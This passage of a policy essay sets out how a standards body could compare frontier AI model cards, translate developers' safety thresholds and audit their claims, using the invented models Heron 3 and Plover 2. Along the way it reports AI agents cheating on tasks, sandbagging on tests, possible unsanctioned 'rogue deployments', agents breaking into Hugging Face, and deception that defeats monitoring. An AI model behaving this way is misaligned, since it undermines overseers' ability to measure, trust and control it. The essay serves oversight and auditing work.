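The body now pairs up the results and sorts them. A pair is comparable if both developers ran the same version of a test and any differences in conditions were too small to matter. It is convertible if the cards contain enough information to restate one result in the terms of the other. The person sorting the pairs should see the test conditions but not the scores, because seeing the scores could tempt them to find reasons to exclude an awkward result.

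| Test | Heron 3 | Plover 2 | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NetMaze (hacking) | 42 of 60 tasks | 48 of 60 tasks | Comparable: same tasks, tools and computing limit, with safeguards off |
| Perplexity on the same texts | 7.4 per token; a token averages 4 characters | 6.0 per token; a token averages 3 characters | Convertible |
| LabFault (biology) | 58%, short answers | 71%, multiple choice | Not comparable |

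Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among six equally likely options. Plover has the lower perplexity per token, but its tokens are shorter, and shorter pieces of text are usually easier to predict. The body therefore converts both figures to perplexity per character. It takes the fourth root of Heron's 7.4, which is 1.65, and the cube root of Plover's 6.0, which is 1.82. Heron is the better predictor because its perplexity per character is lower.

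This conversion works only because both developers used the same texts. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed using perplexity, together with other evaluations, as a common measure for the whole industry. The proposal was part of a plan to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. But Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepts that the values are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify them. For a fair comparison, every developer would have to run its models on the same text, which would have to be new to all of them.

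Some conversions are harder than they look. One developer may report the average success rate of a single attempt, and another the share of tasks its model solved at least once in five attempts. A model with an average of 30% would solve about 83% of tasks at least once in five attempts if it had a 30% chance on every task, but only 30% if it always solved the same tasks and never solved the rest. The body can therefore convert the average only if the developer publishes the result of every attempt.

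Correcting Plover's 71% on LabFault for lucky guesses wouldn't make it fully comparable with Heron's 58%, because multiple-choice and short-answer questions don't test quite the same ability. If each question had four options, the usual correction would give about 61%, close to Heron's score. But OpenAI's o3 and o1 tied on the easier format of the Virology Capabilities Test and not on the harder one, so no formula could have predicted both models' scores on the harder format from their shared score on the easier one.

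### Deciding whether a gap is real

NetMaze is the only fair comparison of hacking ability in the two cards. Plover solved 80% of the tasks and Heron 70%. To judge whether this 10-point gap is more than luck, the body first calculates its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary if the developers had drawn a different 60 tasks of the same kind:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 60 + 0.8 × 0.2 / 60) ≈ 0.079, or 7.9 points

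The 95% interval extends about twice that far on each side of the gap, from about −5 to +25 points. Plover may be much better, or Heron may be slightly better, so the body should not rank them. It also should not report that the models are equally capable, because the data are consistent with a gap of 20 points.

With 600 tasks each and the same success rates, the interval would be about 5 to 15 points, and the body could say with some confidence that Plover does better on this kind of task. About 145 tasks each would have been just enough for the interval to exclude zero. The added tasks would have to be new, because running the original 60 ten times each would give a more precise score on those 60 but reveal little about how the models do on others.

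Publishing the result for each task can narrow the interval with less work. If Plover solved all 42 of the tasks that Heron solved, plus six more, comparing the models task by task would shrink the interval to about 2 to 18 points. If each model had solved many tasks that the other failed, the interval would stay wide. The body can't do either calculation when a card gives a percentage without the number of tasks, so it should treat that result as not comparable.

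A clear gap on one test out of many is also weak evidence that two models differ in capability. If the body compared two equally capable models on 20 tests, it would on average find one gap whose 95% interval excluded zero.

### Translating the capability thresholds

OpenAI's safety framework calls its lower threshold High and its upper one Critical. Google DeepMind's calls all its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, including the lowest. Suppose Heron's developer used OpenAI's framework and reported that its model had reached a "High" level in biology, while Plover's developer used Google DeepMind's and reported a "critical" one. The two labels would mean roughly the same thing, even though Plover's sounds more dangerous.

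METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the companies' frameworks share many parts, such as conditions for halting development, but each takes a distinct approach. The table compares thresholds from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Area | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 3.4 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
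| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known biological and chemical weapons | **High:** gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | **Uplift level 1:** helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale; also covers nuclear and radiological weapons |
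| New biological and chemical weapons | **Critical:** helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without a person | Lets a well-funded team do what would otherwise require one of the world's few hundred leading specialists | No separate level |
| Cyberattacks | **High:** automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of security flaws. **Critical:** does this for many critical systems without a person, or devises new kinds of attack from a general goal | No threshold | **Uplift level 1:** helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
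| AI research | **High:** equals a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant for every researcher. **Critical:** outperforms human research scientists, or delivers a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or doubles the pace of AI progress | **Acceleration level 1:** has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. **Automation level 1:** could replace any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
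| Loss of control | No threshold of its own; a High or Critical model needs extra safeguards if it can act alone for long periods or undermine its safeguards | People rely heavily on the system, which has access to sensitive assets and some capacity for subterfuge | **Tracked level:** hides its actions and understands its situation well enough that Google can't rule out its significantly undermining human control |
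| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | **Level 1 (exploratory):** can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |

The thresholds for known weapons match most closely, because all three companies are concerned with help for people who lack specialist expertise or large resources. But OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind measures it against a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline. A model may add a lot to what a search engine could do but much less to what a 2023 chatbot could do, so a body that compares verdicts should check the baselines first.

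The thresholds for AI research differ enough that a model could cross one company's and not another's. Suppose automated research cut the time for a generation of progress from 20 weeks to 10, and the new pace lasted. That would be roughly the doubling needed to cross Anthropic's threshold, but well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which gives 4 weeks as an example. Google DeepMind requires only a substantial acceleration and gives no number. A model that could replace all the researchers, but at four times their cost, would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's automation level.

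Even two models with the same label from the same company may have different abilities. OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, so one model might get the label for finding and exploiting unknown flaws in critical systems, and another for planning novel attacks.

The same label can also require different safeguards for different risks. In OpenAI's framework, a model at High in AI self-improvement needs stronger security. A model at High in biology also needs safeguards against misuse before release, and one at High in cybersecurity needs further safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At Critical, further development must halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This doesn't rule out release. OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, but initially blocked tasks such as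 creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it widely releases a model that has reached a critical level. It also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, but may accept less if other companies protect similar models no better. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tracked levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement. The framework also has "alert thresholds", which indicate that a model may soon reach a critical level. A reader who mistook an alert for evidence that a model had already reached that level would overstate the danger.

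Anthropic distinguishes its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. To guard against new biological weapons, it recommends security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal the model. In its own plan, it promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, applied to more uses. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. In the current version, Anthropic says it will delay as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, but it does not promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

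A comparison has to name the version of each framework as well as each card, because the frameworks change. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for doubling progress referred to AI capabilities, because readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. OpenAI was preparing another version of its own in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes newer requirements such as safety cases. OpenAI also has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the EU's AI Act, which may define catastrophic risk differently from the first.

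The body could avoid much of the confusion by judging each model against all three companies' definitions. For Heron and Plover, it would ask whether the evidence meets OpenAI's High level in biology, then Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, then Google DeepMind's uplift level 1. Some answers would be "unknown", but both models would be judged on the same questions.

### Why one overall grade misleads

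Journalists and buyers will want to know which card is better overall. Suppose one card scores 9 out of 10 for its biology tests and 3 for its cybersecurity tests, and another scores 6 for both.

| Weight on biology | Weight on cybersecurity | Card with 9 and 3 | Card with 6 and 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 40% | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 40% | 60% | 5.4 | 6.0 |

The weights determine which model ranks first, and there is no neutral way to set them. A bank choosing a model for its software engineers may care more about hacking, while a public health agency may care more about biology. An average also hides the score of 3, which a regulator most needs to see.

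A single grade can still put pressure on companies, as INPO's did on the utilities. But INPO's inspectors spent weeks on each nuclear site before grading it, and could explain the grade to the chief executive in person. If a standards body needs a simple verdict, it could set a minimum for each area. With a minimum of 5, the second card would pass and the first would fail however the areas were weighted, and the first card's developer would know what to fix.

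For everything else, the body should publish a profile by area. The one for Heron and Plover might look like this:

| Area | Heron 3 | Plover 2 | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking ability | 42 of 60 NetMaze tasks | 48 of 60 | Plover may be ahead, but 60 tasks are too few to be sure |
| Biological ability | 58% on short-answer LabFault | 71% on multiple-choice LabFault | No ranking; both models need to take the same test |
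| Biological threshold | High, under OpenAI's definition | Critical level, under Google DeepMind's definition | Similar thresholds despite the labels |
| Completeness of the card | 28 of 40 fields | 25 or 30 of 40 | Depends on whether vague sentences count |

The profile doesn't produce an overall winner, but it shows that the standards body should ask for more NetMaze tasks and that either developer could settle much of the biology question by running the other's version of LabFault. The profile also separates how complete a card is from how capable the model is, so reporting more doesn't make a developer look more dangerous.

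### Running one test on every model

If one tester runs the same test on every model, most of this work becomes unnecessary. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One set of results shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
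| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Nobody could build this table from model cards if each developer chose its own tests. The largest gaps are also hard to dismiss. Grok's rate is about 43 points higher than Gemini 4 Neon's. If Gray Swan ran every scenario equally often, each scenario accounts for 4% of the runs, so this gap must come from at least 11 scenarios.

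The gap between the two best models is much less reliable. Fable 5.2's rate is 3.3 points higher than Astra's, and a single scenario in which Fable nearly always cheats and Astra doesn't could account for the whole difference. A different set of 25 scenarios might reverse their order. The results are also a poor basis for ranking companies, since Google has both the third-best and the worst of these five models.

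A common test measures only what its designers chose to measure, and other testers may define the same term differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An automated monitor reads the record of each run and may miss some cases, so the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST warns that its counts of cheating come from old data, with different models and numbers of samples for different benchmarks. Cheating rates from either source therefore aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's.

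Cheating rates are also little help in judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. To judge that, a tester needs the model without its safeguards, which usually only the developer can provide. A common test also doesn't correct for some models being more likely than others to treat a task as a test. A standards body would do best to run a few common tests itself and use the cards for the questions those tests leave open.

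### Saturated tests and training to the test

A shared test is useful only as long as models get different scores on it. Android Central reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. ExploitBench is saturated, so a later model would score 100% whether it was slightly or vastly better than Astra. ExploitGym still had plenty of room for higher scores.

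A test can saturate below 100%. If 5% of the answers in its key are wrong, a perfect model would score about 95%, and differences between the top models would mostly reflect which errors they happened to match. A saturated test is still useful as a warning about weaker models, for example when a small developer reaches a level that the largest companies passed a year earlier. But it can't support a developer's claim that a strong model is below a higher threshold.

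A model can also score high because the questions were in its training data or because the developer trained it on very similar tasks. An AI agent can also find the solution during the test, for example online. NIST calls this solution contamination when the designers did not intend the agent to have that information and it wouldn't have it in the real situation.

The body can check for such practice by writing new tasks of the same difficulty and keeping them secret. Suppose it gives Heron and Plover 600 public NetMaze tasks and 600 new ones:

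| | Public tasks | New tasks | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heron 3 | 70% | 68% | 2 points |
| Plover 2 | 80% | 60% | 20 points |

Heron's small drop suggests that the new tasks are about as hard as the old ones, so Plover was probably trained on the public tasks or something close to them. Heron scores higher than Plover on the new tasks.

For tests of dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score. It could train a model to refuse the published questions without removing the knowledge behind them. The standards body can rephrase the questions and see whether the model answers. A model may also underperform on its own, which AI researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, testers must then draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper limit for its true score.

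If the standards body sends held-out test questions to a model on the developer's computers, the developer can record them. The body therefore needs to run the model on computers the developer can't monitor, or get an enforceable promise that the developer will delete the questions. It should also replace some tasks every year and publish the old ones so outsiders can look for mistakes. For one round, it should run both the old and new tasks on the same models. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a lower score the next year came from a weaker model or a harder test.

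## Checking the claims and acting on what is found

A complete model card can be wrong even if nobody at the company lied. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms that contractors use to give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and revised a previous risk rating because of it.

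Tests of the model could not have revealed this gap, because they show whether a classifier works but not which traffic passes through it. An auditor could have found it by comparing the traffic records with the classifier's logs. The problems a standards body can catch therefore depend on the access the developer gives it.

### Five checks and the access each one needs

| Check | What the auditor needs | Errors it can catch | Errors it can't catch |
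| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal consistency | The card and its earlier versions | Contradictions, arithmetic mistakes, conclusions that don't follow from the scores | A false statement that the developer repeats consistently |
| The developer's records | Test logs, survey answers, minutes of decisions, records of where safeguards run | Miscounts, tests left out of the card, safeguards that were off | Missing or falsified records; badly designed tests |
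| Rerunning a sample of tests | The model version tested, the questions and the settings | Wrong scores and results that came from a lucky run | Flaws in the test itself; errors in tests outside the sample |
| Held-out tests | The model, on computers the developer can't monitor | Training to the test; abilities that the developer's own tests missed | Careless practices at the company; a model that underperforms because it recognises a test |
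| Continuing access | Staff, internal systems and unreleased models, for months or years | Risks from internal use, gaps between policy and practice, changes since the card came out | Systems the company hides; anything the team has no time to read |

Anyone can check a card for consistency in a few days, and an auditor can use any contradictions to decide which records to request. Those records can reveal small mistakes. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic surveyed staff about how they used its models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section on automated research with some non-public material from Anthropic. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR also considered the sample too small, and a single answer affects the result more in a small survey.

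Rerunning tests is expensive, so an auditor has to choose a sample. If a model card lists 50 test scores and 5 are wrong, an auditor who reruns 10 tests at random has about a 69% chance of picking at least one wrong score. If only one score is wrong, the chance falls to 20%. The auditor should therefore always rerun the few tests used to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, and choose the rest at random so the developer can't predict them.

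### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for such audits. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much to rely on it.

| Level | Time | Access | What it can miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
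| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the model's internals; samples of logs; computing records; interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, staff and decisions, with automated monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

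At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and confirms that the audited model is the one customers use, but still assumes the company is not deceiving anyone. Only the two highest levels address deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by the middle of 2026, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

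Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of the researchers work for organisations that could benefit from more auditing because they evaluate models or insure against AI risks. Even so, the costs look small for this industry. At the low end of the range, auditing five developers once a year at AAL-2 would cost about $5 million, or half of CAISI's budget.

They also warn against judging a company by its best-protected product. An audit can correctly find that the main public model is well protected but miss a riskier version that staff or a particular customer uses. Anthropic's contractor platforms were one such gap. Auditors should examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

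A 30-day review can reach AAL-1 at most. The standards body should do the company-wide work throughout the year and use the 30 days for what is new about the model. Otherwise the auditors would spend much of the month learning who is responsible for what.

### Published reviews of developers' claims

METR has published several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, and METR judged the redactions justified on balance. In such a review, METR critiques the company's argument rather than building its own, so it can miss a danger the company never considered.

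A verdict on a developer's claim needs two parts, one on whether the developer's evidence supports the claim and one on whether the claim is true. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR found the evidence inadequate for Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests. A standards body that could only pass or fail the claim would have had to endorse a weak argument or reject a true statement.

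Some of these reviews have taken much longer than 30 days. METR published its review of Anthropic's February 11 report on the sabotage risk of Opus 4.6 after 29 days. But Anthropic published its next full risk report on August 14, and METR's reviews of two sections came out 67 and 83 days later, on October 20 and November 5. By then Anthropic had released another model, Opus 5.5.

METR has also tried examining several companies at once. From February 16 to March 16, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them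 very hard to shut down. Model cards written for product releases could easily miss this risk because it comes from internal use.

The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have left the pilot silently before agreeing to what METR could disclose about it. They could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR noted this only when it thought the redactions were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and trying not to invite comparisons between the companies. A standards body that exists partly to compare developers could not work that way. It should announce the participating companies at the start and report any that leave.

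In a later, more detailed study of one company, METR analysed about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold that its own safety framework sets for "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders could hardly have raised the question of whether Anthropic had crossed it without data from inside the company.

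### Testing by governments

Government institutes mostly test models and do not audit companies. In 2024, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes (now CAISI and the AI Security Institute) jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The model did worse than human experts on biology questions, but sometimes did better when it had specialist software. The testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have blocked.

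That evaluation gave the public results from testers who did not work for Anthropic. CAISI has since completed dozens more but publishes little about them, so outsiders usually can't compare its results with the developer's model card. The 2026 executive order allows 30 days, which is enough for many tests but not for a thorough look at the company's records.

Governments also need the developer's consent to test a model before release. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had worked with Anthropic before. A model card should therefore state which outside testers had access to that model, and a standards body should ask why a regular tester is missing.

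### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic gave details in mid-October. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

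Anthropic gives evaluators one of three tiers of access, and METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier while it reviews the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, on a partnership that would include model evaluations and adversarial testing.

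The terms had looked worse about a week earlier. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report, cites two people who said that as of October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter in which evaluators call for control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Anthropic meets much of this in its terms for METR, but not in its terms for new evaluators.

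The team's small size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Large banks, by comparison, have teams of resident examiners whose members rotate. Krell is right about a full audit, but six people could follow a random sample of decisions from start to finish. They should publish which areas they didn't examine, so that readers don't assume they approved them.

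### Qualifying auditors and keeping them independent

The White House accord requires companies to bring in outside auditors or evaluators but does not define who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from stricter rules about who may do them. Her criticism is still fair, because nothing in the accord stops a company from hiring the firm that helped design the controls under review.

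An auditor needs several kinds of expertise. Desai points out that people who understand how models behave may know little about internal controls, and vice versa. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation with several grades and separate endorsements for specialties. An auditor could then be qualified to judge cybersecurity tests but need a partner for biology. The standards body could test applicants by asking them to find a dozen errors planted in an old model card and its records. This would be a better way to judge them than a list of degrees, and the body could repeat the test every year with new errors.

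Auditors must also be able to keep secrets. METR (2026) says its own precautions include security tests and audits at least once a year and automatic escalation of alerts that staff leave unresolved for 12 hours. Attackers still stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The tests themselves can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states as a condition that outside testers should by default run hacking evaluations in an isolated environment without internet access, and check the isolation every time. Accreditation should cover both kinds of precaution.

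An evaluator's independence depends as much on access as on who pays it, because a company can put pressure on even an unpaid evaluator by not inviting it back. METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. In August it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Yet it admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected how it designed the pilot and which redactions it contested.

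The standards body could remove most of that pressure by choosing and paying the auditors itself and by making access a condition of membership. A developer could object to an auditor only for a specific conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from someone other than the audited company only at AAL-3 and above, but a body that already collects fees by formula has no reason to exempt the lower levels.

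Rotation is harder in such a small field. US law makes the lead partner on a public company's financial audit step aside after five years, but a frontier developer may release a dozen models in that time. The lead auditor could change every two years, with a few months' overlap, while some specialists stay longer. Auditors and developers also need a waiting period before they hire each other's staff. Companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two developers at the same time. This would protect trade secrets but tie up scarce experts and make it harder to apply the same standard everywhere. A better compromise would be separate teams within one auditing organisation that share a method but not files.

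Someone must check the auditors as well. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US public companies. It would need the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation and government approval for its standards. SAFA could take on this job if it certified auditors, but it should not also run audits, because it would then have to discipline its own staff.

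### From a query to a sanction in 30 days

The schedule below is one way to fit the work into the 30 days that several of the 2026 proposals allow. It assumes that the developer filed its test plan and thresholds before testing began.

| Days | The auditor | The developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 5 | Checks the card for consistency and chooses which tests to rerun | Hands over the draft card, the model and the records |
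| 6 to 10 | Sends written queries | Answers each query within three days |
| 6 to 20 | Reruns the sample and runs held-out tests | Provides technical help but can't see the held-out questions |
| 21 to 25 | Sends draft findings | Corrects the card and points out factual errors in the findings |
| 26 to 29 | Settles disputes and redactions with the standards body | Prepares any extra safeguards |
| 30 | Publishes the findings through the standards body | Publishes the corrected card |

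Suppose the card for the invented model Plover 2 states that a biological classifier screens all traffic. On day 6, the auditor notices that the contractors' platform has no classifier logs and asks why. The developer finds that the classifier was never switched on there, so the developer switches it on, corrects the sentence in the card and checks the old traffic for misuse. The published finding gives the original sentence, the correction and the date of each.

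The original claim should stay visible. Otherwise developers could submit careless cards and let auditors clean them up without harming their reputations. METR handled this well when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, from February 11 and March 3, and published both reviews with an appendix on the differences between them (METR, 2026).

A query is of little use if the developer can ignore it. In August, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about several cybersecurity incidents. Casar (2026) complained in a second letter that the company had released no logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. A standards body without legal powers could have the same problem. It should publish each unanswered query on day 30 and assume the worst about the claim concerned. Financial auditors similarly qualify or withhold their opinion when a company has not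 given them enough evidence.

The standards body could give each claim in the card one of four verdicts: confirmed, unsupported, contradicted or not checked. It would use "contradicted" only for claims that the evidence shows to be false. If the developer disagrees with a finding, the body can print the developer's short reply next to it, but the developer should have no say in the verdict.

Sanctions should depend more on how the developer responds than on the size of the mistake. A developer that finds its own error and reports it promptly might need only a correction and a follow-up audit. One that refuses to correct a contradicted claim would lose its listing as compliant, then face more frequent audits at its own expense, and finally suspension or expulsion. If a developer knowingly made a false claim, the body should refer the case to the authorities, since California can already fine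 developers for some false statements about catastrophic risk. If the body treated every error as misconduct, developers would stop looking for gaps like the one on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

The review may also run out of time. If the developer delivered its records on day 22, the body should publish an incomplete review and give this as the reason. The missing checks would stay marked "not checked", and the developer couldn't advertise that its model had passed.

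### Public, confidential and classified findings

| | Public | Confidential | Classified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contents | Verdicts, model version, dates, limits of the audit, unanswered queries | Held-out questions, trade secrets, weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed | Details that could help someone build a weapon or attack critical systems |
| Readers | Everyone | The body, the developer's board and, where there is one, a regulator | Officials and auditors with security clearances |
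| Main danger | Attackers or rivals learn something useful | The company ignores a bad finding | Few people can check the finding or notice that secrecy is hiding a mistake |

Confidentiality can make staff more candid, as it did when INPO inspected nuclear plants, but it also keeps evidence from the public. The public version of METR's November study of Anthropic omits some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to develop AI faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

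That is a serious argument, but Anthropic is a poor judge of it because the same redactions protect its business. A standards-body committee with no ties to the developers should decide such disputes. It could let the developer redact the methods behind a speedup but not the size of the speedup, since outsiders need that figure to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold.

The body should also limit how long it keeps findings about unfixed weaknesses confidential. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish it, and the body could do the same. It should extend the limit only if publication would still put people at risk. For classified findings, it should at least publish that they exist, which claim they concern and whether the claim held up.

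### When the model changes or something goes wrong

An audit finding can go out of date within days. Even without new training, the developer may add a tool, loosen a filter or send some users to a different model. Brundage and colleagues would therefore attach conditions to each finding and let it lapse automatically when any condition no longer holds. They would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, and use automated monitoring for settings that change all the time.

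A standards body could turn this into a few simple rules:

| Event | What the auditor rechecks | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further training | Every test that decides a capability threshold | Before release |
| Looser safeguards or powerful new tools | Tests with the safeguards on, and tests that use the new tools | Before the change takes effect |
| A serious incident | Every claim in the card that the incident calls into question | First notice in 72 hours, findings in 30 days |
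| A year without other changes | The company's controls and a sample of old tests | The anniversary of the last audit |

A developer might make ten adjustments in a month that are each too minor to trigger a review but add up to a larger change. The body could run the same short set of tests on the public model every week and open a review if the results changed by more than chance would explain. This would also catch changes the developer had not noticed or had not reported.

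After an incident, an auditor needs the logs quickly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. The Indian Express reports that they got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that their worry about deterring other developers from inviting investigators had affected how they wrote and redacted the report.

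Membership rules could settle this before an incident by requiring each developer to preserve the logs, hand over a complete copy within a fixed time and accept whichever investigator the body chose. The investigator would then have less reason to worry about whether the developer would invite them back. The body should mark the affected claims in the card as "under review" on the first day, because customers will keep relying on them in the meantime.

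### Who would act on a finding

One objection is that a standards body with no power over releases can only embarrass companies. Even if it did all of this work well, a developer could still release a dangerous model on day 31.

Embarrassment has some effect. After METR criticised the February risk report, it reviewed Anthropic's planned changes and expected the company to revise the public version. But correcting a report is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying a product. The case for a body without formal power has to depend on what others would do with its findings.

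Customers could act first, for example if a bank or hospital refused to buy a model without a current audit. Desai writes that executives choosing AI vendors need to know what an assessor examined and what it left out. Brundage and colleagues want governments, which are especially large customers, to require audits when they buy AI, with stricter rules for health and defence. But buyers care most about failures that would hurt them, such as leaked data or an agent that deletes files. They have much less reason to reject a model because it might help a stranger make a weapon, so they are likely to do least about catastrophic risks, which are the ones a standards body would be most useful for.

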